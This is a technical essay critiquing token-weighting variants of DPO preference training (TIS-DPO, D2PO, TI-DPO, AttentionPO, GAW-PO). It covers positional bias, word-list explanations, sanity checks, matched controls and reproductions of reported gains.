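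Other methods build an assumption about position into the weights. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced D2PO, which gives token $t$ the weight $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A token's weight therefore depends only on its position.

| Method | Effect of position on the weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO, D version | Rises along long responses | Unintended |
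| D2PO | Falls from the first token onward | DPO changes a model's early predictions most |
| TI-DPO | Adds a bell curve that peaks in the middle | Models tend to neglect the middle of a text |
| AttentionPO | Resets the first token to the average | The first token draws attention whatever it says |

Shao and colleagues report that D2PO beats plain DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard. D2PO's decay also reduces the effect of length, which they count as a benefit. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the weights in a 300-token response add up to 95 and those in a 600-token response to 100. Plain DPO would give the longer response twice the total weight. Some of the gain could come from correcting for length rather than from finding the important tokens.

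For TI-DPO, Yang and colleagues tried several mixtures of the bell curve and the gradient scores.

| TI-DPO weights | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve alone | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Gradient scores alone | 80.2 | 81.0 |
| 70% gradient scores, 30% bell curve | 81.0 | 81.9 |

The bell curve gives the same weights to any two responses of equal length, yet it comes within 0.4 points of the gradient scores on both tests, or about five of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. The reason for the curve is also questionable, because the work that Yang and colleagues cite is about how models use long inputs. We can't infer where in an answer people find their reasons for preferring it from the fact that a model overlooks the middle of a document.

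Their coloured example doesn't seem to include the curve. In the advice "it is recommended that you seek medical attention promptly", "that" is at the centre of the full response, where the curve peaks. With a 30% share for the curve, "that" should have roughly a quarter of the weight of "promptly", even if its gradient score were close to zero. The published weights are 0.02 for "that" and 1.00 for "promptly", so the example may show only the gradient part, or Yang and colleagues may have rescaled the weights.

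AttentionPO corrects for position only by resetting the weight of the first token. In one of the two models that Huang and colleagues used, the first token receives 12.55% of the attention on the response, the second 3.35% and the third 2.55%. After the reset, the second token still has about ten times the average weight in a typical chosen response of 269 tokens. Huang and colleagues say that removing the reset made results worse on all benchmarks, but one of the four scores rose slightly, from 60.8% to 61.1%. The clearest loss was on MT-Bench, where the score fell from 7.19 to 6.93.

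These methods can't all be right about where the important tokens are, at least for the same data and target, so their gains are weak evidence for their assumptions about position. The gains also come from different models and benchmarks, and TI-DPO adds another term to the loss. When Huang and colleagues trained TI-DPO on their own data, it won 35.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 33.6% for the starting model and 49.0% for plain DPO.

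One could test the effect of position directly by training the same model on the same pairs with weights that fall, rise, peak in the middle or stay flat across each response, keeping the total weight per response the same. If only the falling weights beat the flat ones, position would be the likely cause. If all three uneven patterns did, the cause would be something other than where the weight is placed.

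### When position matters in fact

A positional trend can also be correct. Shao and colleagues measured KL divergence, or how far two models' predictions differ, between three instruction-tuned models and their DPO-trained versions. The divergence was largest at the first tokens and shrank along the response. In 1,000 samples, the probability the model gave to each token also rose with position, up to about 0.9. Shao and colleagues argue that later tokens leave little to improve, and that a better opening gives the rest of the response a better basis.

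Giving early tokens more weight fits some targets of importance. Under DPO's convention, an early word like "Sorry" can receive a large share of the reward because it determines what follows. Early tokens also tend to have larger gradients. The formula used earlier, $2(1-p)$, gives a gradient of size 1 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.2 for a token with probability 0.9. But plain DPO already makes smaller updates on predictable tokens, so a decay justified by predictability counts predictability twice.

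The divergence also shows where DPO changed the models, which isn't necessarily where people found their reasons for preferring a response. It is compatible with the rising TIS-DPO weights, because KL divergence counts differences in either direction over the whole vocabulary, while a TIS-DPO weight depends on which model gives a higher probability to the word actually in the response.

The importance of position probably varies with the task. A refusal is often clear from the first few words, whereas a mathematical solution can go wrong on the last line. For problems with checkable answers, rollouts could show whether a positional trend in the weights is real. The experimenter would average the size of the tokens' credits in each tenth of the solution and compare that curve with the average weights. A match would confirm the trend, although the weights could still be highest on the wrong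 tokens within each tenth.

### Which words get the heaviest weights

An estimator can also give certain words high weights wherever they occur. Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the largest average AttentionPO weights, among those that occur at least 100 times in the training data. In the chosen responses for one model, the list includes "True" (12.4% of the total weight in its response), the fragment "idence" (12.3%), "Neutral" (11.8%) and "No" (9.9%). They count seven of the ten tokens in this list as related to binary judgments. The other model's list has more negations, such as "doesn" and "wouldn".

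A token's share of the total depends on the length of the response, so high shares for words like "True", "Neutral" and "Negative" don't establish that AttentionPO mostly detects verdict words. These words are typical answers to classification questions, where the whole response may be only a few tokens long. In an eight-token answer the average share is 12.5%, so the share for "True" could be ordinary there. In the rejected responses, "Ye" averages 82% of the total, which is hard to explain unless those responses are very short. AttentionPO doesn't reset the first token in responses of fewer than five tokens, so the first token keeps all its attention in those responses.

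Multiplying each share by the number of tokens in the response would remove the effect of length, because the average token would then score 1 in any response. AttentionPO's loss already multiplies the shares this way, so the rescaled list would also describe the training more accurately.

Position may also explain "idence". If many of the responses containing it begin with "Evidence", the fragment could be the second token, which gets a lot of attention whatever it is. A list of words alone can't separate the effect of position from that of vocabulary.

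### How much a word list and a position curve explain

To separate them, the experimenter can try to predict the weights without reading the context. The word list predicts that each word will have its average weight from other responses. The position curve predicts the average weight at each position. The share of variance that a set of predictions $\hat w_t$ explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (w_t - \hat w_t)^2}{\sum_t (w_t - \bar w)^2}.$$

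Here are invented weights for the familiar refusal, scaled to average 1.

| Word | Weight | Word list's prediction | Position curve's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| won't | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| That's | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| illegal | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The squared distances from the average add up to 1.60. The word list's squared errors add up to 0.23, so it explains 86% of the variance. The position curve's squared errors add up to 1.18, so it explains 26%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the two explanations overlap. For example, "illegal" usually has a high weight, and here it also comes last. The experimenter should therefore fit both at once and report how much variance each explains beyond the other.

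A real test needs thousands of responses, and the predictions must come from responses outside the test, because otherwise a word that occurs only once would predict its own weight perfectly. For TIS-DPO, it makes sense to use the logarithm of the weight, so that a few very heavy tokens don't dominate the result.

If a word list and a position curve explained 95% of the variance, a lookup table could do nearly everything the estimator does, and a claim that the estimator responds to context would be hard to defend. A high figure doesn't prove that the estimator has failed, though, because a word like "illegal" may matter in most refusals.

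Fitting a curve also can't show whether position causes the weights, because content varies with position. To help separate the two, an experimenter can add the same neutral ten-word courtesy to the start of both responses and rerun the estimator. If the weights follow content, each original word should keep about the same weight relative to its neighbours. If they follow position, the pattern of weights should stay at the same positions while the original words move ten places later.

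### Retraining the estimator

Variation in the weights that the word list and the position curve don't explain could be sensitivity to context or noise. Retraining the estimator with another random seed helps to distinguish them. For the S and D versions of TIS-DPO, a new seed changes the order of the training examples. The P version and AttentionPO don't train a model to produce their weights, so the experimenter can reword their prompts instead.

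Suppose the word list and the position curve together explain 50% of the variance in the weights, and the weights from two seeds correlate at 0.8. Then about 80% of the variance is repeatable, and the other 20% is noise. Of the repeatable 80 points, 50 come from vocabulary and position, and 30 from something else, presumably context. If the experimenter subtracts the predictions from both sets of weights, the residuals correlate at 30/50, or 0.6.

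If the two seeds instead correlate at 0.55, only 5 points of repeatable variance are left after vocabulary and position, and the correlation of the remainders falls to 5/50, or 0.1. Nearly all the apparent stability would then come from the lookup table. A paper should therefore report both the correlation of the full weights and the correlation of the remainders.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If single runs correlate at $r$, then two separate averages of $k$ runs each correlate at

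$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r},$$

so a correlation of 0.6 between single runs becomes 0.75 between averages of two. The runs should also stop at the same point in training, because the log ratios can change a great deal during a single run.

Averaging across runs can't remove an error that every run repeats. TI-DPO's bell curve is the same with any seed, so it would pass this test perfectly.

### Randomising the model

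*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a harsher test, which replaces a model's learned parameters with random ones and compares the explanations from before and after. The parameters can be randomized all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model has learned. For the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a gradient explanation is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the parameters do.

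*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed both this check and the random-label check. In some cases, the explanations from before and after randomisation looked alike but differed on a numerical measure, so it is worth reporting a number as well as showing the pictures.

Token-weight estimators would probably react differently to randomisation. TI-DPO's bell curve would remain even if the model were completely randomised. OTPO might also keep much of its pattern, because two copies of "Paris" start with the same embedding and could remain close together even in a random network. The word would then keep its high weight for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. TIS-DPO's weights would almost certainly change, but passing the test this way would show little, since a fully random model can't predict text.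 The test with random preference labels, described earlier, suits TIS-DPO's S and D versions better, because the contrastive models keep their knowledge of language and lose only the information about preferences.

Passing a sanity check is only weak evidence that an importance method works. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that features of the task can confound the results, and modifies the check to use images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Two gradient methods passed the modified check, so it gave no reason to prefer either. The paper also points out that nobody knows the correct saliency maps, and the same is true of token weights.

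Its design would transfer well to preference data. The experimenter could label the same pairs twice, once with a rule that favours politeness and once with one that favours metric units, and train an estimator on each set of labels. Both datasets contain the same words in the same positions, so any repeatable difference between the weights must come from the labels. A good estimator should shift weight from the polite phrases to the units when the rule changes from politeness to metric units.

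Image experiments also show why stability is poor evidence of correctness. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomised a model layer by layer and tracked two measures of explanation quality. Infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input, rose markedly from the second or third layer. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, stayed almost the same.

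### Comparing estimators with each other

If several estimators are meant to measure the same thing, their weights should agree. Explanation methods often don't, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in 2022. Two simple measures of agreement are the rank correlation within each response and the overlap between the estimators' heaviest tokens. In a 300-token response, two random rankings share on average three of their top 30 tokens, so a 10% overlap is no better than chance.

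Position alone can produce extreme correlations between estimators. D2PO's weights fall steadily along the response, so their rank correlation is −1 with any weights that rise steadily and 0 with TI-DPO's symmetrical bell curve. Two estimators that both favour late tokens will correlate positively on any text. As with seeds, the experimenter should repeat the comparison after removing the effects of vocabulary and position.

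Estimators with different targets, such as OTPO and GAW-PO, can disagree without either being wrong. Comparing the three versions of TIS-DPO would be more informative, because all three are meant to estimate the same token rewards.

Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with attention weights from another model that shares its pretrained base.

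| Source of the weights for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Its own last layer | 60.8% |
| Its own layers combined | 54.8% |
| The other model's last layer | 48.5% |
| None (plain DPO) | 49.0% |

The other model did better with the Instruct model's weights (27.0%) than with its own (21.6%). Such large gaps would be surprising if the sources had produced nearly the same weights. The two models' lists of heaviest tokens in chosen responses also share only three of ten entries, "False", "No" and "Yes", although the lists come from different sets of responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that attention from a stronger model gives stronger results. That may be true, but it also means that a token's attention weight depends on its source, so anyone who offers such weights as an explanation has to say which model and layer they came from.

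## Does better training show that the weights are right?

Papers on token weighting rely mainly on training results as evidence that their weights identify the tokens that matter. A model trained with the weights scores higher than one trained with plain DPO, sometimes by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on a safety dataset, and an automatic classifier labeled 74.4% of its responses safe after plain DPO and 96.7% after the D version of TIS-DPO. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 81.2% and 98.7%.

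Better training shows that the weights are right only if nothing else could have produced the gain. A method can do much better than DPO without any information about individual tokens. SimPO weights all tokens in a response equally, but it also drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a set margin. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT with each method, SimPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 32.3%, compared with 22.9% for DPO and 21.6% for AttentionPO.

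### What else the weights change

Suppose every token gets the same weight $a$. The weighted loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta a \Big[\sum_t q_c^t - \sum_t q_r^t\Big]\Big),$$

which is the DPO loss with $\beta a$ in place of $\beta$. An estimator whose weights average 0.5 has therefore roughly halved $\beta$, and a developer could get that part of the effect by changing one setting. For the model to express a 73% preference for the chosen response, the expression inside the sigmoid has to equal 1. The difference between the two sums must then reach 10 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and 20 if $\beta$ is 0.05. A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference before the pressure eases.

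Smaller weights don't simply act as a smaller learning rate, although the gradient formula suggests they would. TIS-DPO uses the optimiser RMSprop, and GAW-PO and AttentionPO use AdamW. Both optimisers divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so if every gradient halves, the steps stay almost the same.

Weights can also favour one response in the pair over the other. Plain DPO can make both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that some earlier methods therefore add a separate term to support the chosen response. Giving every chosen token a weight of 2 and every rejected token a weight of 1 would have a similar effect, but it wouldn't identify which tokens in either response are important.

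The theory behind TI-DPO doesn't rule out these alternatives. Yang and colleagues prove that their weights make the estimated difference in reward less noisy, assuming that unimportant tokens contribute only independent noise with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The total noise variance is then $\sigma_\epsilon^2 \sum_t w_t^2$, which is smaller than under DPO whenever the weights on those tokens are below 1. A weight of 0.5 on every token would also meet this condition, cutting the noise variance by 75% but halving the signal. They also prove that the best TI-DPO model earns more reward than the best DPO model. That proof assumes the weights are already right, with those on unimportant tokens near 0, so a good training result can't confirm that they are.

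### TIS-DPO with equal and random weights

To test the weights themselves, Liu and colleagues kept the rest of the TIS-DPO procedure and replaced the estimated weights in LLaMA2-7B's training.

| Weights | Safe responses | Harm score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated, D version | 96.7% | 0.1 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Equal (all 1) | 74.9% | 5.8 | 7.8 | 4.1 |
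| Random | 21% | 9.2 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

The equal-weight control produced almost the same safety rate as plain DPO, so the extra term in the TIS-DPO loss can't explain the gain.

The random weights are a much poorer control. Liu and colleagues describe them as random numbers between the clamp's bounds, $L$ = −0.5 and $U$ = 1.5. If this is literally true and every value is equally likely, a quarter of the weights are negative. A negative weight reverses the update, so training makes that token less likely in a chosen response and more likely in a rejected one. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, the model can keep reducing its loss by making negatively weighted tokens in chosen responses ever less likely, which damages the model. The real weights are always positive, so we can infer very little about them from the 21% safety rate with random weights.

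Perhaps the random numbers replaced the log ratios and were then exponentiated. In that case, all the weights would be positive, averaging 1.94 in chosen responses and 0.71 in rejected ones. That would be a fairer control, but it is hard to see why it would make the model so much less safe than equal weights did.

The average size of the weights doesn't explain the gain over DPO. Doubling every estimated weight, which is the same as doubling $\beta$, changed the safety rate only slightly, to 95.2%, and halving them all had a similarly small effect.

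The results for $\mu$, which controls how unevenly the formula spreads the weights, are more puzzling. Setting $\mu$ to 0 would give every token a weight of 1, so the first row of this table comes from the equal-weight run.

| Size of μ | Range of weights in chosen responses | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 74.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 to 2.12 | 96.1% |
| 1 | 0.61 to 4.48 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 0.37 to 20.1 | 95.9% |

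Nearly all of the gain appears at 0.5, and raising the largest possible weight tenfold adds nothing. Perhaps training needs to favour the right tokens only slightly. But the gain could also come from something else the last three rows share, such as a heavier total weight on chosen responses, since the clamp allows much heavier weights in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The chosen responses in this dataset are often refusals, so any extra weight on them should make the model safer. The equal-weight control can't separate the two explanations, because it removes both the uneven weights within a response and any imbalance between chosen and rejected responses.

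Liu and colleagues also plot the reward of the chosen responses while training a model to summarise. It rises under TIS-DPO and falls under DPO, which they take as a sign that the weights help. But the TIS-DPO reward they plot is a weighted sum, so it can rise while the response as a whole becomes less likely, if the heavily weighted tokens gain probability and the lightly weighted ones lose it.

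The S and D versions also need two extra models. To match the compute, Liu and colleagues trained plain DPO for three epochs, which raised its safety rate from 74.4% to 79.8%, closing about a quarter of the gap to the D version. However, repeating DPO isn't quite the same as learning from models that have already been trained with it.

The P version offers some evidence that the choice of weights matters. It uses the same formula and clamp but trains no extra models, and with Mistral-7B it reached a safety rate of 80.1%, slightly below plain DPO. The LLaMA2-7B results look less trustworthy because the P version matches TDPO, the unweighted method on which TIS-DPO builds, on all eight scores other than the win rates. Someone may have copied a row by mistake.

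The P version did much better when Liu and colleagues trained on a different dataset, made up of preference pairs that the language model itself wrote under the harmless and harmful prompts. Safety was 49.8% with plain DPO, 68.3% with the P version and 81.3% with the D version. This makes sense because the P version's log ratio measures which of the two prompts is more likely to have produced a token, and the labels in this dataset record which prompt produced each response. Using the same estimator can therefore raise the score by 18.5 points or lower it by one, depending on where the pairs came from.

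### GAW-PO with uniform and random weights

Dutulescu and colleagues ran a better-matched pair of controls on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT. In the uniform run, every rejected token had a weight of 0.489, the average of the estimated weights. In the random run, each rejected token got a random weight between 0 and 1. In both runs, chosen tokens kept a weight of 1, as in GAW-PO.

All these runs used a $\beta$ of 0.002, the lowest value that Dutulescu and colleagues tried and the one at which GAW-PO did best. At this setting, the difference between the two sums of log ratios has to reach 500 to produce a 73% preference. Plain DPO loses almost all of its performance there, so the uniform run is the better baseline.

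The table gives average scores over three seeds. The last column shows a variant of GAW-PO that sorts the chosen responses into two clusters and compares each rejected token with both clusters' average directions, instead of with one average for the whole dataset.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform | Random | GAW-PO, two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.77 | 17.12 | 16.74 | 17.67 |
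| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 17.53 | 16.91 | 17.01 | 17.36 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 | 76.81 |
| Omega 500 (mathematics) | 12.33 | 13.20 | 13.53 | 14.20 |
| AGI Eval (reasoning) | 65.49 | 65.12 | 64.26 | 66.37 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 | 67.24 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 | 63.01 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 | 28.21 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 | 57.05 |
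| GPQA (questions) | 35.04 | 34.75 | 34.82 | 34.90 |
| MMLU (questions) | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 | 69.79 |
| Average | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 | 46.60 |

Training with the estimated weights scored 2.09 points higher than training with uniform ones. This is evidence for GAW-PO because the uniform run has the same low $\beta$ and the same average penalty on rejected tokens.

Most of the improvement still needed no token weights. The starting model averages 39.86 on these benchmarks. GAW-PO gained 7.96 points over it, and the uniform run gained 5.87. A developer who picked a constant near one half and lowered $\beta$ would have got about 74% of the improvement without computing any alignment scores.

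HumanEval+ accounts for 56% of the remaining 2.09-point gap, and across the other ten benchmarks the gap averages 1.00 point. GAW-PO beats the uniform run by 12.95 points on HumanEval+. About half of that difference arose because uniform training lowered the score from the starting model's 68.84, and the other half is improvement under GAW-PO.

The two-cluster variant makes the HumanEval+ result look even less reliable. Its weights follow the same principle, but it scored 63.01, almost as low as the uniform run. With four or eight clusters, the score was back to about 75.6. Runs at this very low $\beta$ seem to score near either 63 or 75, and the cause may have little to do with which tokens the weights favour. The model might be formatting its code differently, though this is a guess. The spread between seeds is only 0.6 to 1.4 points, but if the seeds affected only the evaluation, another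 training run could score quite differently.

Without HumanEval+, the averages are 45.07 for GAW-PO, 44.96 for the two-cluster variant and 44.07 for uniform weights. Both estimators therefore beat uniform weights by about one point, and this advantage is the more convincing part of the result.

The random control is less well matched. GAW-PO's weights can lie only between 0.27 and 0.73, while 54% of the random weights fall outside that range. The random weights have a standard deviation of 0.29, while GAW-PO's can't exceed 0.23 even if every token is at one end of its range. The random run scored 1.27 points below the uniform one, so uneven weights that carry no information can lower the score, and a wider spread probably lowers it more. Some of GAW-PO's 3.36-point lead over the random weights must come from this harm.

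The same result is also evidence against regularisation as a possible explanation. Random disturbances during training sometimes help a model by stopping it from fitting its data too closely, so uneven weights might have helped regardless of where they fell, but they didn't in this experiment.

### TI-DPO with its parts removed

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with several versions of TI-DPO and scored each in six categories, including mathematics and instruction following. The averages below count each category equally.

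| Version | Average of six categories |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |
| Uniform weights | 56.6 |
| Full weights, no triplet loss | 58.3 |
| Gradient scores without the bell curve | 58.5 |
| Full method | 60.7 |

The triplet loss is an additional term that pulls a newly generated response towards the chosen one and away from the rejected one.

The full method beats uniform weights by 4.1 points, and removing the bell curve cuts that lead by 2.2 points. More than half of the advantage therefore depends on a curve that contains no information about any word. The other 1.9 points could come from information about the text in the gradient scores, but the results include no measure of spread, so we can't tell how much they would vary between runs.

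Yang and colleagues tried to link weights and performance more directly by comparing six benchmarks. The average weight on a benchmark correlates at 0.65 with TI-DPO's gain over DPO. Two of the six gains don't match the paper's main results, and using the main results raises the correlation to 0.87. But the average weight on a benchmark doesn't show which tokens have high weights. Shuffling the weights within every response would change neither the averages nor the correlation.

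The TI-DPO paper also correlates the average of the five heaviest weights in an answer with whether the answer was correct, using 100 questions from each benchmark. The correlations range from 0.18 to 0.35, so this average accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in correctness. Even this relationship could simply reflect the model's confidence, since TI-DPO's gradient scores depend on the model's most confident prediction and a model may be more confident when it is right.

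### Attention from other layers

AttentionPO's results also vary by model and benchmark. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it scored lower than plain DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B-Instruct but clearly higher with the Base-SFT model (49.7% against 38.5%). With the Base-SFT model, it also scored higher on AlpacaEval without the length correction, but slightly lower on the other two measures.

It would be easy to run an exact control for AttentionPO that gives every token equal weight. AttentionPO's weights average 1 within each response, so making them equal turns its loss into plain DPO. The control would therefore be DPO trained with AttentionPO's own settings, a $\beta$ of 0.005 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The main comparison instead takes DPO's settings from an earlier search by other researchers.

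Huang and colleagues tried attention from layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the last layer worked best, but that the first layer also did better than the middle ones. The first-layer result casts some doubt on the idea that attention shows which tokens matter to the verdict. In the first layer, tokens have not yet exchanged any information, so the attention a token receives can depend only on which token it is and its position. If weights like these train a model better than weights from the middle layers do, a good training result doesn't require weights that reflect what the responses mean.

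They also tried attention rollout, which combines all the layers to trace how much the final output draws on each input token.

| Weights | AlpacaEval, no length correction | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Last layer | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Attention rollout | 54.9% | 6.71 | 48.2% |

Rollout did worse than the last layer on all three. But Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which combined attention agreed better than raw attention with reference scores for token importance. That work used different models and tasks, so the two findings don't contradict each other. They suggest that the weights that best describe importance may not be the ones that best train a model.

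Another of their experiments kept the relative weights within each response and changed only the scaling. Removing the usual multiplication by response length, and raising $\beta$ to 2.0 to compensate, lowered Arena-Hard from 52.1% to 44.6% and MT-Bench from 7.19 to 6.79, but raised length-corrected AlpacaEval from 60.8% to 62.0%. Because the relative weights were the same in both runs, their accuracy can't explain these changes in score.

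### When other researchers rerun a method

A gain is more convincing if other researchers can reproduce it. Each row below compares a weighting method with plain DPO in tests run by people who didn't invent that method.

| Method | Tested by | Score | Plain DPO | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Yang and colleagues | 61.1 | 57.7 | Average of six benchmarks and three models |
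| TIS-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | 41.34 | 41.02 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
| TI-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | 40.91 | 41.02 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
| TI-DPO | Huang and colleagues | 35.4 | 49.0 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
| OTPO | Huang and colleagues | 51.3 | 49.0 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |

The second TIS-DPO result is a difference of only 0.32 points, or about one and a half standard errors if the three seeds are treated as independent. It doesn't refute the original safety results, since these benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, code and factual questions. The rerun also normalised the weights within each response, which would have removed any part of the original gain that came from heavier total weights on chosen responses.

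Each group that ran these tests was also presenting its own method, so it had less reason to tune the others carefully. Huang and colleagues used settings from a thorough search for most of their baselines, but not for TDPO, TI-DPO and OTPO. Even TDPO barely improved on the starting model, so poor settings could explain TI-DPO's low score just as well as poor weights could.

In tests by Dutulescu and colleagues, GAW-PO had the highest score, 41.99, which was 0.97 points above plain DPO, but the methods used different learning rates.

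| Method | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| TI-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO and TIS-DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained both methods at the higher rate and varied $\beta$, the two behaved similarly at the larger values of $\beta$. The main comparison uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, so much of the 0.97-point difference may come from the learning rate.

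The gap between the two methods appears at a $\beta$ of 0.01 and below. Plain DPO performs best near 0.02, but GAW-PO at 0.002 performs better still. This comparison is fairer because each method uses its best $\beta$ and both use the same learning rate. However, it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the token weights, because a constant weight of 0.489 also keeps the model from collapsing at 0.002.

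### Better controls

A good control keeps everything about the estimated weights except the information being tested. The simplest way is to reuse the same numbers in a different order. The table uses the previous section's invented weights for the familiar refusal. They add up to 5.

| Word | Estimated | Flat | Shuffled | Shuffled within class | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
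| I | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| won't | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| That's | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| illegal | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Flat weights give every token the average weight of its response. They preserve any imbalance in weight between chosen and rejected responses and between pairs, which a single constant for the whole dataset would not. Shuffled weights also preserve the spread of weights within each response. The within-class shuffle follows the same rule as the blinded test for readers, but with only two classes, content words and function words. In a longer response, the experimenter would also restrict swaps by position.

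Together with plain DPO, these runs split the total gain into parts.

| Difference in score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Flat minus plain DPO | The overall size of the weights and the balance between responses |
| Shuffled minus flat | Unevenness without information |
| Shuffled within class minus shuffled | Word class and position |
| Estimated minus shuffled within class | Finding particular tokens |

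The four differences add up to the full gain over DPO. A claim that the estimator finds the tokens that matter depends mainly on the fourth difference.

Reversing the order gives the largest weight to the token that had the smallest, and so on. If the order of the weights matters, this run should do worse than the run with shuffled weights. If it does about as well as the run with the estimated weights, the order did not contribute to the gain.

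A random shuffle leaves, on average, one token per group in its original place, whatever the group's size. In groups of five, a fifth of the tokens would keep their own weights on average, making the control look better than it should. The experimenter can avoid this by accepting only shuffles that move every token. For GAW-PO, only the rejected responses need shuffling.

Each version also needs its own tuned learning rate and $\beta$. If the experimenter tunes these only for the estimated weights and reuses them for the controls, the controls are at a disadvantage. It would be better to try the same few settings for every version, choose the best for each on data that the final tests don't use, and then compare the results.

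The experiment needs a moderate amount of compute. Training six versions three times each takes 720 GPU-hours before any tuning, assuming each run takes 40 GPU-hours, as a GAW-PO run does. The shuffled and reversed versions reuse the estimated weights, so the experimenter computes those only once. The three runs of each version should use different training seeds, because evaluating a single model repeatedly can't show how much results vary by chance between training runs.

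### If performance is the goal

For a developer who only wants a better model, it largely doesn't matter whether the weights are right. The weights are useful if training with them improves the model, just as a learning rate is judged by its results.

Even that developer should care about the controls, because they show whether computing the weights is worthwhile. At a $\beta$ of 0.002, GAW-PO used 63 GPU-hours to compute its weights and scored about two points higher than a constant weight, which needs no such computation. Some developers would gladly use that much computation for two points. With a different dataset or a higher $\beta$, the same computation might bring no improvement, and they wouldn't know without a uniform run.

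The reply doesn't help anyone who wants to use the weights as an explanation. If estimated weights beat every shuffled version, that is good evidence that they measure gradient usefulness, at least on average, but not that they measure a token's share of the reward or its salience to a reader. A poor result doesn't prove the weights wrong either, because weights can be right about another target and still fail to improve training, as the signed version of P2T suggests.

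A training result is also an average over a whole dataset. Suppose an estimator places its weights well in one response out of five and no better than chance in the rest. Over 209,000 pairs, that fifth could easily be enough for training with these weights to beat training with shuffled ones. But someone who looked at the highlighted tokens in a single response to find out why people preferred it would have a four-in-five chance of seeing weights that were no better than chance.
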